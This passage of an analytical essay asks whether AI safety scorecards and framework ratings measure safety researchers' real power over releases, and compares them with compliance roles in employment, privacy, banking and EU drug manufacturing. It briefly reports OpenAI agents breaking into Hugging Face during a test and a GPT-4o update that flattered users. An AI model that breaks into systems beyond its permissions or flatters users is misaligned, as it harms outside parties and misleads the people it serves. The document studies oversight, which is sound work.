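Some of these classifications are debatable. The elicitation indicator, which concerns drawing out everything a model can do, partly measures how openly companies describe their methods, so it could move to the first class. Military use fits none of the classes well, because it depends on contracts as much as on policies. A company's response to incidents can include withdrawing a model, so it could count as evidence of power. Adding that indicator and the two on whistleblowing policies would bring the last class to six of 37, which is about the most it could include on a generous reading.

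The three indicators in that class also provide little information about researchers. The evidence for risk governance comes mostly from companies' own frameworks. Company structure covers the powers of owners, directors and trustees. Reporting culture is the most relevant because it covers whether companies punish employees who object, but employees who are safe from punishment can still be overruled every time. None of the 37 indicators measures how often a safety team's findings changed a training run or a release.

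If the reviewers had weighted the indicators equally within each domain, power over decisions would have made up 12.5% of the overall grade. (Risk governance is a quarter of one domain and the other two indicators are half of another, which adds up to the equivalent of three-quarters of one domain out of six.) Documents and technical work would each have made up about 44%. The reviewers chose their own weights, so the true share could be higher or lower.

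The Index combines the work of different groups of staff, but it doesn't count lobbyists as safety researchers. Only one indicator directly concerns the work of policy staff, and it measures which rules a company supports rather than how much it spends on lobbying. Reviewers criticised OpenAI for opposing SB 53 and changing its position on legislation in Illinois, so a company that hired 50 lobbyists to fight safety bills would probably lose marks.

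The overall score mixes openness with evaluators' power because it averages grades across six domains. Suppose the company behind Kestrel scores 2.0 overall, a C. It then publishes the standing instructions it gives its models, signs some voluntary codes and supports a few bills, which raises its information-sharing grade from D to B. That two-point gain in one domain adds 0.33 to the overall score, enough for a C+. The company would deserve credit for being more open, but its evaluators would have no more power than before.

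The reviewers did notice when a company's conduct fell short of its policies. The Future of Life Institute scored Meta's whistleblowing policies at 4.7 out of 10, not far below OpenAI's 5.4, but reviewers lowered Meta's governance grade because the company was enforcing an agreement that barred a former director from criticising it. Checking policies against conduct is a good approach, but reviewers could do it here only because the dispute became public. If an executive quietly ignores a safety warning, reviewers have nothing to compare with the policy.

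### What companies said about their safety teams

The survey could have filled some of these gaps. The Future of Life Institute asked companies to list the teams that work mainly on technical safety research, describe their work and give the approximate number of full-time technical staff on each. Only Z.ai gave a number, reporting more than ten people in its Safety Center, which works on immediate product safety, such as preventing users from bypassing a model's safeguards.

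OpenAI named eight subteams and projects, Anthropic named four teams "and more", and Meta named two. Without staff numbers, these lists don't show whether the teams grew, or grew as fast as the rest of the company. They also go out of date quickly. OpenAI named Johannes Heidecke as one of its two safety leaders, and he left in July, the month the institute published the Index.

The institute also counted published research relevant to extreme risks. Anthropic had 46 publications from 2023 to May 2026, Google DeepMind 40, OpenAI 28 and Meta 9. These counts are reasonable evidence that researchers at those companies have time and computing power for such work, but not that anyone uses the results when deciding whether to release or delay a model.

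One survey answer is better evidence of influence than any of these lists. OpenAI reported that outside testers finished their work only after many teams inside the company were already using the model, so their completed results came too late to affect the decision to start using it internally. The institute asked companies about the timing of outside tests, but its questions on safety teams did not cover when a company's own evaluators first saw a model or what happened if they objected.

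### OpenAI's grade and its chief executive's power

OpenAI shows that a company can describe its governance fully without giving safety staff the final say. Its *Preparedness Framework* spells out each step of a release decision, but the chief executive can reject the Safety Advisory Group's advice. The reviewers gave OpenAI a C+ for safety frameworks, the second-highest grade of the nine.

The Index's first recommendation to OpenAI is to remove leadership's ability to override the group. OpenAI's C+ alone doesn't show that leadership has this power, and a reader who saw only the table might conclude that OpenAI's safety staff have more authority than Meta's or Google DeepMind's.

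Those two companies' grades don't reflect how clear their decision rules are either. Under Meta's framework of April 2026, the Chief AI Officer approves releases, and either that officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk can require more tests or safeguards. Google DeepMind's framework of the same month refers only to an "appropriate governance function", and the Future of Life Institute could not tell which body, if any, could halt a release without executives' agreement. But Google DeepMind got a C and Meta a C-. Reviewers had other reasons to mark Meta down, including its undisclosed thresholds for chemical and biological risks. It is reasonable to count these in a grade for the whole framework, but doing so makes the grade a poor measure of who has power.

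The grading scale has the same weakness. To earn an A, a company needs clear thresholds, safeguards and governance, with strong accountability and documentation. The scale doesn't require that anyone outside the executive team be able to block a release. In principle, a company whose chief executive makes every decision could get an A if it documented that arrangement clearly, although some reviewers would probably refuse to give it one.

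A framework may also describe more than the company has put into practice. In the survey, OpenAI chose "implementation in progress" for its framework, a year after publishing the current version. Anthropic and Meta described theirs as substantially implemented, and Google DeepMind described its own as fully implemented. The institute could not verify these answers, and a cautious company may choose a lower option than a confident one at the same stage.

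### Twelve frameworks and 65 criteria

In December 2025, SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management, published a stricter assessment, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). It scores the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in AI and in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each of the 780 scores comes with the relevant quotations, the reasoning and a suggested improvement, so anyone who disagrees with a score can see how it was reached, which is impossible with the Index's averages.

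The totals were very low, with a median of 18% and a range from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. The "peer ceiling", the score of a hypothetical company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion, was 54%, so the firms could have improved substantially by copying one another.

Of the four areas Stelling and colleagues assessed, risk governance had the widest gap between the median score (20%) and the ceiling (75%). They suggest that companies can borrow governance practices from other industries, while methods for analysing AI risks may still need to be invented. If so, low governance scores are harder to excuse than low scores for risk analysis, because a company can write down who can stop a launch without a scientific breakthrough.

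The median score on the governance criterion for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero. Anthropic scored 75%, and G42, Cohere and Microsoft scored 25% each for mentioning a similar role without describing it in detail. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. The researchers also found that frameworks often use phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development, and that it wasn't clear who made the final decision or held a veto.

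This last finding directly concerns safety researchers' authority, but a company could score better on the criteria for risk officers and auditors by expanding a different group. It could greatly improve its governance score by appointing a lawyer as chief risk officer and building an audit department, even if its evaluators could still only give advice.

Stelling and colleagues scored whether a written commitment was present, not how good it was. They list this as a limitation, along with the possibility that companies may not do what they have committed to in writing. They conclude that frameworks currently work better as tools for companies to develop their own risk management than as a way for outsiders to hold companies to account.

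Future of Life Institute took its framework indicators and some of its evidence from SaferAI, so their agreement that Anthropic has the best framework is weaker evidence than two independent assessments would provide. SaferAI's scores are also older, and Anthropic has since replaced the policy that SaferAI ranked first.

### The case for grading what is public

Scorecards can only use available evidence, and companies control most of it. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it often can't tell whether a company has poor safety practices or has good ones and discloses little about them. It accepts official statements as true because it can't check them, and it warns that its method may undervalue things that are hard to observe, such as safety culture. Given these limits, grading companies on documents is more honest than guessing who wins their internal arguments.

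Disclosure is also valuable in itself. Stelling and colleagues argue that when one company commits to a measure, its rivals find it harder to claim that the measure is impractical. A safety researcher whose managers call a measure impractical could point to a competitor that already takes it. Public scores may also matter to potential hires and regulators.

Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions". His evidence was that more than half of the companies now take part, although they had shown little or no interest at first. Their participation suggests that they care about their grades. It is weaker evidence that safety researchers gained influence, because the people who answered the survey may have been policy staff trying to avoid bad publicity.

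Axios notes that the institute has long pressed for aggressive action on catastrophic risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. A panel less worried about such risk might have given higher grades throughout, but it would still have had very little evidence about decisions.

The survey would be a good place to ask how often executives follow their safety staff's advice to stop or delay a model. Companies that wouldn't say how many safety researchers they employ would probably skip this question too, but readers could at least see which companies didn't answer.

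### Four claims about the effects of regulation

Researchers, campaigners and companies have also claimed more directly that regulation changes how AI companies behave. None of the four examples below cites the hiring of lobbyists or lawyers as evidence. Four examples are too few to show how often other observers make that mistake, but they illustrate better evidence.

The Future of Life Institute observes that five companies published and updated fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. Its evidence concerns documents. The timing alone would be weak evidence that the laws shaped them, but some of the wording comes almost directly from the law. Anthropic's compliance framework gives more than 50 deaths in a single incident, or $1 billion in damage, as an example of large-scale harm, which is very close to the definition of catastrophic risk in California's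 SB 53. Meta's framework promises employees a way to report any "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety", a phrase that also appears in SB 53.

These borrowings are good evidence that the law changed what the companies wrote. They might also affect technical work. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and Anthropic reserves "catastrophic" in its scaling policy for even more extreme events. An evaluator who wanted to test for a smaller disaster could now cite a document that covers it. But the institute says the frameworks "have weak teeth" and sometimes lack clear decision authority, so it doesn't claim that its evidence extends to decisions.

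The second claim is Anthropic's warning that laboratories might "dial back" their safety programmes without SB 53. This prediction concerned technical work, so the institute's research count provides a rough check. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta together had 39 safety publications in 2025 and 23 in the first five months of 2026, a pace of about 55 a year. Published research has therefore not declined since the law took effect, but nothing connects the increase to the law. Part of the increase could come from different counting methods, because the institute took over the list from an earlier researcher in mid-2025.

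Counting commitments instead of publications gives a less favourable result, because Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally less than two months after SB 53 took effect. The law may still have prevented worse cuts.

The third claim does concern the rules for making decisions. Not For Private Gain describes the concessions that two attorneys general won from OpenAI, including a rule that directors consider only the mission when they make safety decisions. Future of Life Institute also records that, after outside pressure, OpenAI gave up a plan to end its nonprofit's control of the company. The rule is better evidence about power than a longer framework would be, because it limits what directors may consider. It doesn't show that they have decided anything differently, and the concessions did not come from an AI law.

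Only the fourth claim has good evidence of an actual decision. Anthropic says it switched off Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 to comply with a government directive, and the Future of Life Institute describes the same order. The government clearly changed what a company released, though it used export controls rather than an AI safety law.

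## Compliance officers and technical experts in older regulated industries

Binding rules for frontier AI are too new for anyone to know how they affect a company's experts over ten or twenty years. Large employers, technology companies, banks and drug makers have been regulated for much longer, and researchers have studied what changed inside them. AI companies differ from all of these in important ways, but the older cases show which arrangements gave specialists influence and which mostly produced paperwork.

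### Strengthening, displacement or no effect

A larger compliance staff could give technical experts more authority by giving their findings legal weight. If so, a company would likely follow its experts' advice more often after a law takes effect, show them new products earlier, and give them a larger share of the budget. Kestrel's evaluators would win some of the arguments that evaluators lost over its predecessor.

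Compliance could instead displace the experts by turning safety into paperwork. The company would produce more assessments, sign-offs and training courses, while its experts spent more of each week on forms and less on tests. Managers would start to treat a finished report as proof that the product was safe.

The experts may also be unaffected. The lawyers file their reports, the researchers carry on as before, and executives make the decisions they would have made anyway. From outside, this looks much like displacement, because both produce many documents and few changed decisions. Telling them apart requires knowing how the experts spent their time, and how often executives followed their advice, before and after the law. The effects could also differ between departments of the same company.

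The studies below measure only things close to experts' power in this sense, such as who got promoted, whether engineers changed a product and how much risk a bank took.

### Employment law and symbolic compliance

The best-known theory of displacement comes from American employment law. Lauren Edelman's *Legal Environments and Organizational Governance* (1990) traced personnel practices in 52 organisations using event-history analysis, which models when each organisation adopts a practice. Edelman, a sociologist, found that the civil rights mandates of the 1960s made arbitrary management look illegitimate, and that employers responded by expanding due process for their workers, at least formally.

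Edelman next asked what those formal changes achieved. The Civil Rights Act banned discrimination at work without clearly defining it. Talking About Organizations' *Organizations and Law* explains, in its notes on Edelman's 1992 article, that employers had to decide for themselves what discrimination meant and how to measure compliance. Edelman used a national survey of 346 organisations to study how they created offices and rules that made their compliance visible.

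She later developed this into a theory called *legal endogeneity*, in which companies shape the law that is supposed to constrain them. The privacy scholar Ari Waldman (2020) sets out the steps in *Privacy Law's False Promise*. When a law is unclear, compliance professionals decide what it requires. They tend to interpret it in terms of efficiency and the company's legal risk, and they build policies, training courses and offices to match. As these become common, judges and policymakers start to accept them as evidence that a company has obeyed the law, whether or not they reduce discrimination.

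In AI, part of the last step came early, because legislators based some of their rules on frameworks that companies had already written. Those frameworks can still have substance, but a regulator who judges a company by a document the company wrote could easily repeat the judges' mistake.

Edelman's theory explains how symbols can replace substance, but not how often they do. In *Best Practices or Best Guesses?*, Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly (2006) tested how seven kinds of diversity programme affected the share of managers who were white women, black women or black men. They combined a survey of 708 private workplaces with the workforce reports those workplaces had filed with the federal government between 1971 and 2002. They compared each workplace with itself over time, so stable differences between employers could not produce the results.

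The programmes that worked best made someone responsible for the outcome. The table shows the average change in the odds that a manager belonged to each group, leaving out results that were not statistically significant.

| Programme | White women | Black women | Black men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity committee | +19% | +27% | +12% |
| Full-time diversity staff | +11% | +13% | +14% |
| Affirmative action plan | +9% | | +4% |
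| Diversity training for managers | | −7% | |
| Diversity in managers' evaluations | +6% | | −8% |

Odds are the share of managers from a group divided by the share who are not, so a 19% rise in odds is a smaller rise in the share. In workplaces that set up a committee, white women started at 23% of managers, or odds of about 0.30 (0.23 ÷ 0.77). A 19% rise brings the odds to about 0.36, or a share of 26.2%. Black women went from 1.4% to 1.8% of managers. The gains are modest, and the data can't show whether anyone reached the top ranks, because the federal reports put almost all managers in one category.

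Diversity training was the most popular programme that the government didn't require, and one of the least effective. It worked better in workplaces that also had a person or committee responsible for diversity. This suggests that a course on responsible development at an AI company will do little unless somebody has the job of following it up.

The study also allows a rough comparison between lawyers and diversity specialists. Having an in-house attorney was associated with higher odds for white women (about 13%), slightly lower odds for black women and no clear change for black men. Kalev and colleagues describe the effect of legal staff as limited. Full-time diversity staff improved the odds for all three groups. An employer that hired only a lawyer would have expanded its compliance function but had less consistent results than one that hired diversity staff.

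Enforcement also mattered, but mainly when it reached a particular workplace. Becoming a federal contractor made an employer subject to affirmative action rules, but did not by itself increase diversity in management. A government compliance review raised the odds of white women and black men being in management by about 8% each, and a discrimination lawsuit raised the odds for all three groups. Employers seem to have been able to live under a rule for years without changing much until it was enforced against them.

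Other research in this field suggests that compliance departments can have a slower, indirect influence. Edelman and Stephen Petterson found in 1999 that equal-opportunity departments did not increase diversity on their own. The departments did expand recruitment programmes, as Kalev and colleagues report, and those programmes increased diversity. Similarly, a compliance department at an AI company might have no say over a release but still get the evaluators a bigger budget, which they later use to produce a finding that executives can't ignore.

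Compliance departments can also outlast the pressure that created them. Kelly and Dobbin's *How Affirmative Action Became Diversity Management* describes how active enforcement and unclear rules in the 1970s led employers to hire antidiscrimination specialists. The Reagan administration cut back enforcement in the early 1980s, but by then antidiscrimination programmes had supporters inside companies, and many survived under a new name. The size of a compliance department is therefore a poor guide to how strictly regulators are currently enforcing the law.

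None of this proves anything about technical experts. An employer that became keener on diversity might both create a committee and promote more women, and comparing a workplace with itself over time doesn't rule that out. A diversity manager also argues about hiring, where a bad decision rarely costs as much as delaying a model. Still, the committees in this study mostly monitored progress and proposed remedies, and they did more for women than any other programme. Specialists can apparently change outcomes without a veto, as long as someone is responsible for the result and management can see whether it is improving.

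### Privacy officers and the engineers below them

Privacy is a closer comparison because the companies are often of the same kind and the work involves changing software. There are two conflicting accounts of what privacy compliance staff achieve.

The optimistic account comes from Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan, who study law and information. For *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground*, they interviewed chief privacy officers whom others in the field had named as leaders. These officers said they did much more than the patchy American privacy statutes required. They treated privacy as a matter of keeping customers' trust, and the most successful had influence with the chief executive and reported directly to the board. They also made senior managers in each business unit responsible for privacy and placed trained staff close to the people designing products.

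Privacy officers benefited from uncertainty about what regulators would require. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American privacy enforcer, kept expanding what it counted as unfair treatment of consumers. Companies couldn't be sure that last year's practices would satisfy it, so they needed someone senior who could anticipate what it would object to next. Some of the officers got their jobs because of FTC cases against their employers.

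The international comparison in Bamberger and Mulligan's *Privacy on the Ground* supports this explanation. They found strong privacy officers in the United States and Germany, while countries with more detailed rules, such as France and Spain, tended to have compliance processes that stayed separate from daily practice. This complicates a simple reading of Edelman, in which vague law is the problem, but the two accounts are compatible if vagueness helps specialists when an active regulator might reject the company's interpretation, and helps the company when nobody will. A detailed rule removes that uncertainty, but it can also reduce compliance to a checklist.

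In *Designing Without Privacy*, Waldman (2018) looked for the effects of these officers' work at lower levels of their companies. Over 16 months he interviewed nearly 80 people who designed technology products, along with 14 lawyers at private firms. Many of the designers took privacy to mean encryption or a notice to users. Several had never met a privacy specialist at work, and eleven remembered hearing about privacy only when they joined. Engineers usually made privacy decisions themselves as issues arose, and often had more urgent work.

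His account of Google shows how little a formal checkpoint can achieve. The company created a privacy team in 2010 after several failures, and engineers had to clear their designs with it and with the legal and marketing departments. According to former employees, the privacy review came at the end of the design process, and the team mostly wanted to know whether anyone could hack the product. One recalled a manager saying that "privacy checked the boxes, so we can go ahead". The team could apparently have objected, but only to a finished design, and several engineers thought it did not want to get in the way.

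Waldman later spent nearly four years on wider fieldwork and came to a harsher view. In *Industry Unbound*, he argues that managers weaken privacy staff by moving budgets elsewhere, isolating their departments and placing them under unsympathetic bosses. Executives also require researchers to get approval before publishing, which is close to what Daniel Kokotajlo alleged at OpenAI. Most of the privacy professionals Waldman describes believe in their work, but their companies give them narrow tasks until they see those tasks as all that privacy involves. In an interview with TeachPrivacy, he said that relying on internal governance was itself flawed because corporate structures co-opt the people who work in them.

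Each side has a sampling problem. Bamberger and Mulligan's early study rested on nine leading officers, according to Waldman, and people with a reputation for success are likely to describe successful programmes. But they told the privacy scholar Daniel Solove that for their book they also interviewed regulators and engineers in the same companies. Waldman found about a third of his interviewees through other interviewees, and he says his sample doesn't represent all engineers. Both accounts may be accurate, because a privacy officer can have the board's full attention while an engineer three levels down has never heard of the privacy policy.

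If that is right, an AI company executive who says that safety staff are included in decision-making may be telling the truth, even if their involvement changes nothing. The people who build training environments and set launch dates would know better whether it does.

Waldman's account, though pessimistic, also reports that companies which had faced strong regulatory intervention were better at making privacy part of design. Kalev and colleagues found much the same with lawsuits and compliance reviews. In both fields, a regulator's attention to a particular company seems to have advanced the specialists' cause more than the existence of a law did.

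### Chief risk officers at banks

Banking is a more direct test of whether a specialist's rank matters. Chief risk officers estimate how much a bank could lose and argue for limits on what traders and lenders may do. Like AI safety researchers, they often object to decisions that would make money in the short term.

In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2010) built an index of how strong and independent risk management was at the 74 largest listed American bank holding companies. A bank scored higher if it had a chief risk officer, if that person was an executive officer and well paid compared with the chief executive, and if the board's risk committee was experienced and active.

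Banks whose risk functions scored well in 2006, before the financial crisis, were less exposed to large losses during it. Ellul and Yerramilli found the same pattern across 2000 to 2008 after allowing for size, profitability, the chief executive's incentives and stable differences between banks. In the version they published in 2013, which covers 1995 to 2010, banks with stronger risk functions had lower *tail risk* (the danger of rare but extreme losses) and a higher return on assets. They also had fewer bad loans during the crisis.

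This is probably the best evidence that a specialist's standing can affect how much risk a company accepts. But the index combines several features, so it can't separate the effect of the officer's rank from that of the board committee. Directors who were becoming more cautious might also have promoted the bank's risk officer as one of several changes, and statistical controls only partly account for that possibility.

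Bankers also had a financial reason to listen to risk officers. A bank loses its own money on bad loans, at least until the government rescues it, and the cautious banks in this study earned more. If an AI model helped someone cause a catastrophe, most of the harm would fall on people outside the company, so an AI executive could overrule a risk officer and still serve shareholders' short-term interest.

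American regulators have since made seniority a legal requirement. Bank Director's *Do Risk Committees and Chief Risk Officers Make Banks Safer* described rules, drawn up after the crisis, that require banks with at least $50 billion in assets to have a qualified chief risk officer who reports directly to both the chief executive and the risk committee. This gives the officer a regular way to take a warning to directors if the chief executive ignores it.

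According to the same article, Fifth Third, a bank in Cincinnati, set up a compliance committee in August 2002 and renamed it the risk and compliance committee a year later. Someone counting risk committees by name would have recorded a new one in 2003, whether or not its work had changed.

### The Qualified Person

Unlike these specialists, a drug manufacturer's *Qualified Person* in the European Union has the legal power to stop a product. Under Directive 2001/83/EC, the EU's main law on medicines for people, a Qualified Person must certify each batch before the manufacturer may release it for sale.

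A manufacturer or importer of medicines must always have at least one Qualified Person available, either on its staff or under contract. The job normally requires a university course of at least four years in a subject such as pharmacy, chemistry or medicine, and two years' practical experience of testing medicines at a licensed manufacturer. A company can't give the post to a lawyer who lacks this training and experience.

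Suppose a factory makes a batch of 100,000 blood-pressure tablets. The Qualified Person must be satisfied that the factory made and checked the batch in line with the law, good manufacturing practice and the medicine's marketing authorisation, the licence that sets out its approved ingredients, production method and quality limits. This means checking that the ingredients came from approved suppliers, the production records are complete, the laboratory results fall within the limits and someone has investigated anything unusual. For a batch made outside the EU, the importer must generally also repeat the laboratory tests in the EU, unless an agreement with the exporting country makes this unnecessary.

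EU guidance lets Qualified Persons rely on colleagues and the factory's quality system for some of this work, as long as they have good reason to trust both. If the records show that a drying oven ran too hot for twenty minutes, they would ask for an investigation. They may still certify the batch if the tablets meet every approved limit and the investigation shows that the fault didn't meaningfully affect quality. If the fault did, the batch stays in quarantine, and the chief executive can't lawfully overrule the decision and ship it.

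Certification goes in a register that the company must keep for at least five years and show to inspectors on request. EU countries must enforce the Qualified Person's duties through administrative measures or a professional code of conduct, and may suspend a Qualified Person who faces disciplinary proceedings. Whether a Qualified Person could also be sued or prosecuted depends on national law. The company also remains responsible for its medicine, and the Qualified Person's signature doesn't release it from liability.

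Qualified Persons are personally responsible for the batches they sign for, and signing for a bad one could end their career. This gives them a good reason to refuse a manager who wants to rush. It could also make some of them too cautious, and patients suffer if a factory holds back a medicine they need. The system limits this problem by keeping the Qualified Person's decision fairly narrow. Regulators have already decided that the medicine is safe and effective enough to sell, so the Qualified Person decides only whether a particular batch is the medicine that regulators approved.

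The Qualified Person has a veto but is not fully independent of the company, which pays them and can replace them, though it must tell the regulator immediately if it does so unexpectedly. The company can employ several Qualified Persons and ask another to look at a disputed batch, but that person would take on the same responsibility by signing. The directive also allows a manufacturer who personally has the right qualifications to do the job.

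### What separates influence from paperwork

Specialists in these industries have different combinations of protections. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires many organisations to have a data protection officer. These officers differ from the Qualified Person in that the law protects their jobs but gives them no veto.

| Specialist | Access to the top | Protection from dismissal | Power to block |
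|---|---|---|---|
| Chief risk officer at a large American bank | Reports to the chief executive and the board's risk committee | No special protection | Depends on the bank |
| EU data protection officer | Reports to the highest level of management | Company may not dismiss or penalise them for doing the job | None; advises and monitors |
| EU Qualified Person | No guaranteed access to the board | Company must tell the regulator about an unexpected replacement | Batch can't go on sale without their certification |

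Seniority has the best statistical support, from the bank study, although that study's index also measured the strength of the board committee. Access to the top appears in almost every successful case. The federal affirmative action rules that Kalev and colleagues quote also required employers to give the responsible person "authority, resources, support of and access to top management". The evidence for protected tenure is weaker, because none of these studies isolates its effect. The case for it is mostly common sense, since an expert whom the company can dismiss at will has to consider the risk of dismissal before objecting.

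A power to block is useful only if the specialist has the information, time and willingness to use it. Google's privacy team had a checkpoint but, according to its engineers, approved products with little scrutiny. The Qualified Person's veto is stronger because its holder faces consequences for signing too easily, can compare results with written limits, and works under a regulator that inspects the records. If an AI company gave its head of evaluations a veto without any of these supports, it might soon become a formality.

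Timing also matters. The successful privacy officers placed trained staff with the designers, while the engineers Waldman studied met privacy staff only at the end of the design process or never. This supports OpenAI's argument for bringing safety staff closer to the people who train its models.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

The largest difference is that AI has no settled tests for whether a frontier model is safe. A tablet's specification might set the amount of active ingredient to within a few percent, and two competent laboratories should agree on whether a tablet meets it. Evaluators can disagree about whether a model has crossed a dangerous threshold, and Anthropic has admitted that one such judgement was becoming more subjective. An AI version of the Qualified Person would have to decide whether a product was safe, not just whether it matched something regulators had already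 approved. That is much more power to give one employee, and it would be harder to hold that person liable for an honest mistake.

Releasing a frontier model is more like approving a new drug than releasing another identical batch of an existing one, because each new model is supposed to be different. In the EU, public authorities decide whether to approve a new drug, not someone on the manufacturer's payroll.

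Quarantine also works differently for AI models. Drug tablets do nothing while they sit in a warehouse, but a company can use an unreleased model to work on its own code, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. A veto over release would come too late in both cases. It would have to cover training and internal use, which have no obvious equivalent to the moment a batch ships.

AI companies also differ in who asks for caution. In the privacy studies, it was usually compliance staff, and engineers had to change the product. At AI companies, it is often the scientists who test the models. They may persuade other engineers more easily than a privacy lawyer would. But a compliance department can also grow without taking up their concerns, a possibility the privacy research doesn't really test.

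Researchers will struggle to repeat these older studies at AI companies. Kalev and colleagues used data from 708 workplaces, where employers reported the outcome every year. Ellul and Yerramilli studied only 74 banks, but they could compare how those banks fared in a financial crisis. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, and the disasters their safety staff try to prevent are so far mostly hypothetical.

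A narrower version of the Qualified Person could still work. An AI company could require a named evaluator to certify that the company had run every promised test on the version it was about to release, and that the results fell within its published limits. This would stop executives from skipping a test or quietly shipping a different version. It would not have stopped OpenAI's GPT-4o update that flattered users, since an honest evaluator could have signed the certificate without testing for flattery.
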